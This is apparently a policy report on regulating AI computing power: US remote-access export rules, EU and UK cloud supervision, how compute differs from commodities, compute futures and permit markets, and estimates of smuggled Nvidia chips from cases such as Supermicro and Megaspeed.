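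According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre gives such customers access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. It avoids the ambiguity described above because an H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16) whether one counts its 16-bit or its 8-bit operations. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. At 34% utilisation, they would need more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule restricts far more than frontier training.

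An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of its own buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share work as a unified whole. The limit may not apply across separate providers, however. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected clouds could have 7,000 chips and stay under the limit at every one. The published summaries mention no shared record that would reveal this.

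The duties continue after the sale, so a data centre that starts serving restricted customers above the limit needs permission for chips it already owns. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Chip sellers thus have to vet the cloud companies they supply, which in turn have to vet their own customers. Data centres that already served restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing used only to run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

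The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. American companies can receive chips in the first five countries without a licence, but the exporter must file monthly reports giving each shipment's product, quantity, destination and parties involved. Those reports could be the start of a chip registry for the region. The rule also stops chip designers in the newly controlled countries and several others from avoiding the foundry presumption by counting transistors, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion rule.

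BIS may have trouble defending its authority over rentals of computing power. It had advised that this was a service outside its export rules, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says that serving Chinese customers from abroad has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past arrangements contestable. If Congress passed the Act, a sector-wide standard would have a firmer legal basis.

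The United States now requires customer checks for much of the world's rented AI compute, though for a limited purpose. The rule depends on the customer's nationality, so it places no duty on an American developer training a dangerous model in Texas. The provisions described here also don't require data centres to protect model weights.

### How the EU supervises cloud companies for banks

The EU already supervises the largest cloud companies directly, because banks and insurers rely on them so heavily that one failure could interrupt payments across Europe. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate technology suppliers as "critical".

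Every financial company must keep a register of its technology contracts. A bank could not tell from its own contracts if half the industry used the same data centre. The authorities therefore combine the registers to see how many institutions depend on a supplier, how important those institutions are, whether they use the supplier for essential functions, and how easily they could switch. Compute records are not combined in this way.

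In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of 19 companies. It includes the four big cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which together with their parents own about 61% of the world's AI compute. It also includes IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and the data-centre company Equinix. Meta and CoreWeave are not on the list.

One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each supplier. That authority can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. Outside the EU, it can inspect only if the supplier consents and the other country's government doesn't object. Financial companies may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year of its designation, which gives the authorities a company that is subject to EU law.

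A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total. The authorities can use the penalty to obtain information, access and progress reports, but not to force a supplier to follow their recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal. If the risk remains, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service as a last resort.

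The UK has a similar system. The Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the Bank of England and two financial regulators supervise them under rules in force since January 2025. These suppliers must test how they would cope with serious disruption and report major incidents. The regulators can't fine them but can criticise them publicly, or restrict or ban the services they provide to financial companies. But a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged it to act.

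The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) shows that regulators can inspect global cloud companies without owning them or licensing every customer. An AI standard could copy its pooled registers, local subsidiary requirement and daily penalties. It would need different criteria for choosing which companies to oversee, because a provider may be unimportant to banks and still have enough accelerators to train a frontier model. It would also have to handle customers who want the provider's checks to fail, such as a developer hiding a training run, whereas banks want their providers to pass DORA inspections.

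### Confidentiality and companies that own their chips

Customers may object that the records expose their business, since even chip counts and hours can show when a big training run began. Google and Amazon rent hardware to Anthropic while developing their own models, so a standard should require providers to keep compliance staff separate from the teams that build AI. Whoever pools the records should see only customer names and totals. These limits would deal with most of the problem as long as the checks used only billing information. Checks that required reading customers' code or data would need confidential computing methods, which are still unproven.

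Companies that own their chips are a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent, have slightly less than half the compute of the five leading developers. Most of the rest is in the data centres of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, where the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties there, but a company has little reason to report itself, so an outside inspector would have to compare its declarations with chip designers' sales records, electricity use and the data centre's own logs.

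### Neoclouds and customers who move abroad

Identity checks would cost a neocloud more per customer than they would cost Amazon. A size threshold would help, since a frontier training run would take too long on 5,000 H100s. But customers can split their work across providers, so small providers can't be exempted completely. They could send the regulator a short list of their largest customers and leave detailed investigations to larger providers. A neocloud that needs revenue to repay its loans may still be reluctant to turn away a large customer, so penalties would have to exceed the income from that customer.

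If only American providers checked their customers, a developer could also rent in a country with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on adoption by many governments. The November rule partly avoids this problem by attaching duties to the chip, so a cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil must follow American rules if it wants Nvidia hardware. Other governments may resent this, especially if Washington changes the conditions every few months. Customers can also avoid American exporters' checks by moving to a data centre that uses Huawei chips, though the hardware is slower and the software is harder to use.

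## Where computing power differs from oil, steel and uranium

A bulk commodity is a good that many producers sell in interchangeable units, by weight or volume, at prices set on exchanges. Crude oil fits this definition well. Steel comes in many grades, but it fits fairly well because buyers can usually switch suppliers. Such goods are hard to hold to a common standard because a buyer who dislikes one seller's conditions can go to another, and nobody can easily tell who produced what after blending or melting.

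Some financiers expect compute to become a commodity like oil. When CME Group (2026), which runs several American commodity exchanges, announced plans to trade compute, chief executive Terry Duffy called it "the new oil of the 21st century". If he is right, customers will find it easier to avoid any supplier that asks questions they would rather not answer. At present, compute differs from oil in most of the ways that matter to a regulator, though some of the differences make a standard harder to enforce.

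### Producers, prices and units

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) compares Nvidia's position in high-end chips to the influence of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. It puts Nvidia's market share above 80% and concludes that the company largely sets the price of its chips. By contrast, OPEC's members pump well under half of the world's oil, and oil prices change by the second on public exchanges. Having fewer producers helps a safety standard for the reasons already given.

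Rental prices for computing power are mostly private. According to the *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, companies mainly negotiate prices in confidential deals, and these vary dramatically with the provider, the region and the terms. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an hour on an H100 chip cost $2.74 in an index of neocloud transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 in a sample of only 36 listings.

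Private deals are inconvenient for investors but useful for enforcement, since buyers and sellers on an exchange usually never learn each other's names.

Traders also disagree about what one unit of compute is. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a Standardized Compute Unit, equal to one H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. Kalshi, a prediction market, prefers separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200 (Bulusu, *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units*, 2026). The exchange company ICE plans a contract on an index that adjusts computing capacity for energy use (Finance Magnates, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). S&P Global Energy, which publishes commodity prices through its Platts service, now issues 16 compute prices a day. It prices four Nvidia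 chips, each rented with or without the risk of interruption, both per hour and per million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces).

Identical chips are less interchangeable for training than barrels of the same crude, which make the same fuel however many sellers they come from. Ten thousand accelerators scattered over a hundred data centres train a large model much more slowly than the same number wired together. This helps a safety standard work, because a developer refused by the large providers can't easily assemble a substitute from small ones.

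### Weight, storage and service life

An accelerator is worth far more per kilogram than oil or steel, though less than gold. The table uses round, assumed prices. *AI Token Futures Market* puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000 before the 2023 shortage and over $40,000 during it. The plug-in card version weighs about 1.2 kilograms.

| Good | Assumed price | Price per kilogram | Weight of $1 million worth |
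|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $4,000 a troy ounce | $129,000 | 8 kg |
| H100 card | $25,000 | $21,000 | 48 kg |
| Steel | $700 a tonne | $0.70 | 1,430 tonnes |
| Crude oil | $70 a barrel (136 kg) | $0.51 | 1,940 tonnes |

Even if any one of these prices doubled or halved, the accelerator would still be worth tens of thousands of times more by weight than steel or oil, though the order of steel and oil could reverse. A smuggler can carry $1 million worth of H100s in a few suitcases, which makes border controls harder to enforce. But their high price also makes tracking affordable. A $50 check adds 0.2% to the price of an H100 but would add about 70% to the price of a barrel of oil.

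Carrying chips in suitcases is also of little use for frontier training. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s, which would fill nearly 4,800 eight-chip servers. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh more than 600 tonnes, excluding cooling and network equipment.

Nobody can store unused compute. *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, points out that an idle hour on a chip is lost for good, whereas a company can keep oil or copper and sell it later. If 10,000 H100s stand idle for 30 days, their owner loses 7.2 million chip-hours. The CFTC cites electricity as a precedent, since consumers must use most of it as it is generated.

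A company that expects a limit on compute can't save up chip-hours in advance, which helps a standard somewhat. But it can still hoard chips, or hurry to train a model before the limit takes effect. A trained model is in practice a store of past compute, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost.

Accelerators outlast oil, which burns once, but not steel, which can last for decades and then be recycled. New generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, and owners commonly assume that a chip stays useful for six years, though it may stay useful longer. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that since January 2026 rents had risen 160% for the H200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

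A rule that covers only new chips would work better if chips had short lives, but rising rental prices give owners a reason to keep old chips running or resell them.

### Control after the sale

An accelerator keeps its identity for life, and one that supports attestation can prove that identity over a network. Of the differences between computing power and bulk commodities, this one helps a chip registry most. Traders can blend crude from two countries in one tank, and nobody can then tell where a particular barrel came from. Steel mills mark their products, but melting them for scrap destroys the marks.

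Unlike an oil producer, a chip designer keeps some influence over its product after selling it, because an accelerator's owner needs the designer's drivers, firmware and programming tools. The designer can therefore add a check to chips it has already sold by including it in an update that customers want. But a chip keeps working with old software, and its owner may go without the latest improvements to avoid being found.

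Unlike physical commodities, computing power can be used remotely, which is the reason for the November rule on rentals. Remote use undermines any rule about who possesses the hardware, but it also leaves the user dependent on a provider who can cut off access. A buyer who has taken delivery of oil no longer needs the seller.

### A unit that changes every year

A tonne of steel supports about as much weight as it did ten years ago, but an operation on a chip now contributes much more to an AI model's abilities. Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and ways to prepare data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured this progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval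 of 5 to 14 months.

If the halving time is h months, then after t months a limit of L operations allows as much as this many operations did at the start:

L × 2^(t/h)

With a halving time of eight months, the factor over three years is 2^(36/8), or about 23. The next table applies the formula to a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Its last column shows how many H100s, running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, could later match what 38,000 did at the start.

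| Estimate | Gain per year | What 10²⁶ operations are worth after three years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 6,400 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,700 |
| Dario Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 4 times | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 600 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 260 |

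The estimates vary widely, and there may be no single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations and found that most of the gain came from changes that save more compute in larger models. The biggest was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper concludes that small models have improved much more slowly than the usual figures imply. The last column of the table may therefore overstate what a small developer can do after three years.

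A regulator could lower the limit to compensate. At the central rate, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ within three years to keep stopping the same models. That is less than half the threshold at which the EU presumes "systemic risk", and it would cover many companies that the original limit deliberately left out.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given ability, and the performance effect is that the developers with the most compute can reach new abilities first. A limit on compute therefore works better for monitoring the leading developers than for keeping an existing ability scarce. Efficiency gains matter less for other parts of a standard. A requirement that every accelerator prove its identity,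 or that a data centre guard its models against theft, works the same however much a chip can achieve in an hour.

### The steel and aluminium club that never opened

In October 2021 the United States and the European Union gave themselves two years to negotiate a Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminium. They wanted to favour metal made with low emissions and to act against countries whose subsidised mills produced more than the market needed. They also wanted to end a dispute that began in 2018, when the first Trump administration, citing national security, imposed tariffs of 25% on foreign steel and 10% on aluminium. During the talks the United States let in a quota of European metal without these tariffs, and the EU suspended its retaliation.

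American negotiators proposed a club whose members would give one another's metal favourable access to their markets and charge outsiders tariffs that rose with the emissions from production. To join, a country would have to meet emission standards and stop adding to the glut. The proposal rewarded countries that met the standard with market access, much as the trade provisions of the Montreal Protocol did.

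The talks missed their deadline because each side already had a policy it would not give up. The EU was introducing a carbon border levy, which charges importers for the emissions behind their goods. It feared that the club's tariffs would break world trade rules, and it wanted a permanent end to the American tariffs. The United States refused to promise that and wanted its own steel exempted from the levy.

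The two sides also lacked a common measure of emissions. Washington did not ask its trade commission to calculate the emissions of American steel and aluminium products until mid-2023, and the report was due in January 2025. The two sides extended the truce instead of agreeing on a club. In March 2025 President Trump restored the full steel tariff and raised the aluminium tariff to match it, and in June he doubled both to 50% for most countries.

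An accelerator standard would start from a stronger position than a steel standard, because the countries most likely to form a club control nearly all of the supply of advanced chips. The United States and the EU make only about 11% of the world's steel, and China makes over half, so an excluded mill had plenty of other customers. Measurement would also be easier, because a chip's speed is on its specification sheet, whereas examining a steel beam doesn't reveal the emissions from making it.

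The dispute over existing policies could easily recur, this time over American export controls instead of steel tariffs. Partners might accept a common standard only if the United States stopped imposing its own country-by-country restrictions, and the United States might want to keep both the standard and the restrictions.

### Insuring Russian oil

In December 2022, during the first winter of the war in Ukraine, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian crude carried by sea at $60 a barrel. They wanted to reduce Russia's income without removing its oil from the market, which would have raised prices everywhere. They could not control the oil itself, so they controlled the insurance that most tankers needed. Twelve mutual insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims such as those for oil spills,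 and most of them operate under the laws of countries that set the cap.

Companies in those countries could insure, ship or finance Russian oil for other buyers only if the price was at or below the cap. An insurer doesn't see what a refinery in India pays, so the rule relied on attestations. The trader kept proof of the price, the shipowner got a statement from the trader, and the insurer got one from the shipowner. A company that collected these papers in good faith was safe from punishment even if the reported price turned out to be false. Dishonest traders could report a price below the cap and hide the difference in inflated shipping charges.

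Russia also responded by bypassing the insurers. Obscure companies bought old tankers and sailed them with Russian insurance, doubtful insurance or none. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that this "shadow fleet" carried about 70% of Russia's seaborne oil by mid-2024 and had cost around $10 billion to assemble.

Simple arithmetic explains the growth. If the market price is P, the cap is C and the outside fleet adds a cost of e to each barrel, a seller gains by leaving the system when:

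P − C > e

Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the price is $75, the cap is $60 and shipping outside the cap adds $8. A seller who leaves the cap gains $7 a barrel, or $4.9 million on a cargo of 700,000 barrels, so an old tanker that costs $35 million pays for itself in eight voyages. Lowering the cap would take more money from sellers who stayed but also make leaving more profitable. The EU and the UK cut the cap to $47.60 in September 2025, and the United States did not join them.

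An identity check under a compute standard is a small burden for honest developers, so it gives them almost no reason to move to a provider outside the rules, but a developer who can't get chips at all will pay a great deal for an alternative. Rules that attach modest conditions to a sale should therefore create a smaller outside market than rules that forbid it.

A separate chip industry is harder to create than a separate tanker fleet, because thousands of tankers already existed and their owners were free to sell them. A new chip industry has to build fabrication plants, and Dutch export controls keep it from buying EUV machines. Rented computing power is harder to control than chip production, because an owner can switch existing chips to a new customer within hours.

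### Uranium as the closest match

Uranium resembles compute more than oil does. Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's supply, and Canada and Namibia produce most of the rest. Only four companies enrich large quantities for power stations: Russia's Rosatom, the European company Urenco, France's Orano and China's CNNC. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most reactors, or about 90% for weapons. Accountants can track the material through each stage, and laboratories can often tell where a sample came from by its isotopes and impurities.

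The amount of material needed also has a physical minimum. An enrichment plant divides its uranium into an enriched product and a waste stream, so the total amount of uranium-235 must balance:

natural uranium needed = product × (share in product − share in waste) / (share in natural uranium − share in waste)

Making highly enriched uranium requires a known minimum of natural uranium, but no comparable minimum is known for training an AI model. The IAEA's benchmark for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of metal at 90% enrichment. Producing that takes about six tonnes of natural uranium if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A better plant can extract more from the waste, but even a perfect one would need about 3.5 tonnes, so inspectors can rely on that figure for decades.

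Reactors also need new fuel every year or two. A supplier can therefore eventually force a customer to shut down its reactors by stopping deliveries, although the spent fuel contains plutonium, which poses a separate danger. An accelerator needs only electricity, so a customer that Nvidia cuts off can keep running the chips it has.

Uranium has few civilian uses, mainly power, research and medical isotopes, and only about 440 power reactors operate worldwide. An order from a country without a reactor is suspicious in itself. Accelerators are used to recommend films, translate text and design drugs, so a large order is little evidence of the buyer's intentions. This seriously weakens a standard based on customers' purposes. A standard based only on customers' identities and how much compute they use avoids most of this difficulty.

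Financial trading, however, does not seem to have weakened nuclear controls. Most uranium is sold under private long-term contracts, and specialist firms publish the prices. American traders have been able to buy uranium futures since 2007. These settle in cash, so a speculator can bet on the price without receiving any uranium.

### Compute futures in late 2026

CME Group wants to trade compute in much the same way. In August 2026 it announced two futures contracts, which fix a price today for something at a later date. One covers the H100 and the other the newer B200, and each represents a month's rent of that type of chip. The contracts would settle in cash against indexes from a start-up, Silicon Data. A cloud company that feared a fall in rents could sell contracts, and a developer that feared a rise could buy them. Lenders that accept GPUs as collateral would also get a public estimate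 of what the chips can earn.

CME planned to begin trading compute futures on 5 October. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the agency received more than 100 responses to its request for advice. On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is now unlikely to begin before early 2027.

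Competitors are waiting too. Besides its energy-based contract, ICE has plans with the data company Ornn, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Nodal Exchange intends to use an index from the company Compute Desk, and the trading firm Architect is building an exchange for chips from several makers. Duffy has complained that Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

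The CFTC is mainly concerned about manipulation, because it could be profitable. Suppose, hypothetically, that an index averages the prices of 10,000 chip-hours of rentals a day, and a trader rents 2,000 of them at $1 above the market rate. The average rises by 20 cents, and keeping it there for 30 days costs the trader $60,000. If the trader also holds contracts on 10,000 chips for that month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, they gain $1.44 million from the 20-cent rise.

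Andrawes Bahou, the head of Compute Desk, told the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals would probably invite manipulation. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company's index competes with Silicon Data's. But Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, also warns that related companies could trade with one another in a thin market to create an impression of demand. The trading firm DRW, which backs Silicon Data, plans to trade the contracts itself.

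The delay is partly due to market concentration. The agency notes that dominant firms may have enough pricing power to move an index. Compute is easy to regulate because it has only a few large suppliers, but this also makes it a poor commodity. A market with many independent providers would make compute a better commodity and harder to regulate.

### What a real market would change

Cash-settled futures would have little direct effect on a safety standard, because the expiry of a contract doesn't change who owns or uses the chips. A large, anonymous spot market would have a much greater effect. If a developer could buy an hour on any suitable cluster through an exchange, the provider might never learn whose model it was training. The CFTC has asked whether compute markets raise unusual concerns about money laundering and identifying customers. The White House wants a better financial market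 for compute so that start-ups and universities can get access to compute.

China has something close to a public spot price for computing power. Shanghai Metals Market's *SMM Computing Power Midday Review* gave an average rent of 17.194 yuan per chip-hour on 16 October 2026, based on 19 benchmark prices. One of these is for H100s in the Yangtze River Delta, although the United States has restricted sales of that chip to China since 2022. The review also describes 128 H100 servers offered in Shenzhen under a five-year contract.

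A chip could also pass from its first buyer to a new owner through resale. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023, and other AI cloud companies have also borrowed against theirs. If one of them defaulted, its lenders might have to sell tens of thousands of accelerators quickly, and high rents for old chips would attract many bidders. A registry that recorded only the first sale of each chip would not show the new owners.

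Exchanges can also help enforce a standard. The London Metal Exchange accepts metal for delivery under its contracts only if the producer meets rules on responsible sourcing. A compute exchange could accept only providers that check their customers. For a cash-settled contract, the index could leave out rentals from providers that don't. Platts already restricts its assessments to capacity that meets a published specification, though the specification covers the service and not the safety of its use.

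### Permits to train

A government could create a different market by making developers buy permission to use large amounts of compute. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a system modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and sell permits within that total. The number of permits a run needed would also depend on an independent assessment of its risk:

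permits needed = operations × risk multiplier

If a well-protected developer received a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one received 2, the careless developer would need four times as many permits for the same run, so safety work would save money. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating, and part of the revenue from selling permits could pay for auditors in poorer countries.

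Christoph reports that emissions under the EU scheme have fallen by about 47%, though other policies contributed. He concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might divide their work to stay below the threshold. A more serious problem is that tradable permits allow offsetting, and a dangerous model does not become safer because a competitor trained less. The risk multiplier reduces this problem only if assessors can measure the risk reliably.

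At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, the cap would also have to fall by about 65% a year just to hold abilities constant, while the EU's carbon cap falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline. The permits would have very few buyers. If the five leading developers held permits in proportion to their compute at the end of 2025, the market would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. One rich developer could buy up permits to keep a rival from training, which would be far harder in a carbon market with around 10,000 plants.

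## How much computing power escapes the rules

American export controls on AI chips are the largest test so far of a rule that relies on a concentrated industry. The United States introduced them in October 2022, tightened them in October 2023, and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. Chinese companies have still obtained a lot of computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and buying from Huawei.

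### How Epoch AI counts smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are diverted from legitimate trade and then resold to buyers in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the total twice, once from diversion and once from resale.

The estimate of diversion starts with cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and investigators have missed other cases, so Epoch AI adjusts for both. In simplified form:

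smuggled compute = alleged diversion × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged compute arrived, and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 282,000 × 0.5/0.25, or 564,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's simulation instead draws a random value from a range for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median result is about 530,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

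Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. In the simplified sum, a rate of 10% gives 1.4 million and a rate of 80% gives 176,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its median of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch AI uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that buyers import without a dealer, its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

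The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. It is also about 17 times the 38,000 H100s needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, though it is split among many buyers.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged compute. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

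### Other estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results in H100-equivalents:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval for the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000–599,000 |
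| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers carried more of the newer, faster chips. The three estimates are less independent than they seem, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method.

Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

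Tracing individual shipments finds much less. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis has not said how many chips it counted, but Tom's Hardware converts the estimate into 1.5 to 2.1 million by assuming that it covers only the chips' power use. If the estimate also includes servers and cooling, the total is about a million chips, based on the 1.5 kilowatts per GPU that Epoch AI calculated for CoreWeave.

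Nvidia calls the problem negligible. A spokesperson said that governments, researchers and the media had found "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The percentage is plausible if it means a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China in the Supermicro case is about 0.3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. But court cases cover only smuggling that investigators have found.

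The spokesperson also called smuggled chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic compute. But by Epoch AI's figures, the publicly alleged smuggling cases alone amount to about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

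According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Many reports describe this whole amount as diverted chips. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of the servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They also say that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants ended up there, but they don't give a total. The defendants allegedly used false documents and non-working replicas to deceive inspectors.

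Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to a court filing reported in October in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). His plea does not prove the case against the other two. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the case.

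Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. The company said the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating with the investigation (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*).

Other prosecutions are smaller. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million. Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people of arranging the illegal export of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China.

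### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted servers equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China or been in storage.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments described the case in November 2026 but announced no charges, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

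On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Megaspeed now needs a licence to receive American exports, and the department will probably refuse one, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing is an administrative measure and does not establish guilt.

Megaspeed denies illegally transferring AI chips to China. In December 2025, it said inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence that it had done so, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*.

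Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House members on 1 December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", as WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports. Two days later, he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. He also said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, although he had earlier claimed that Nvidia had counted every GPU there.

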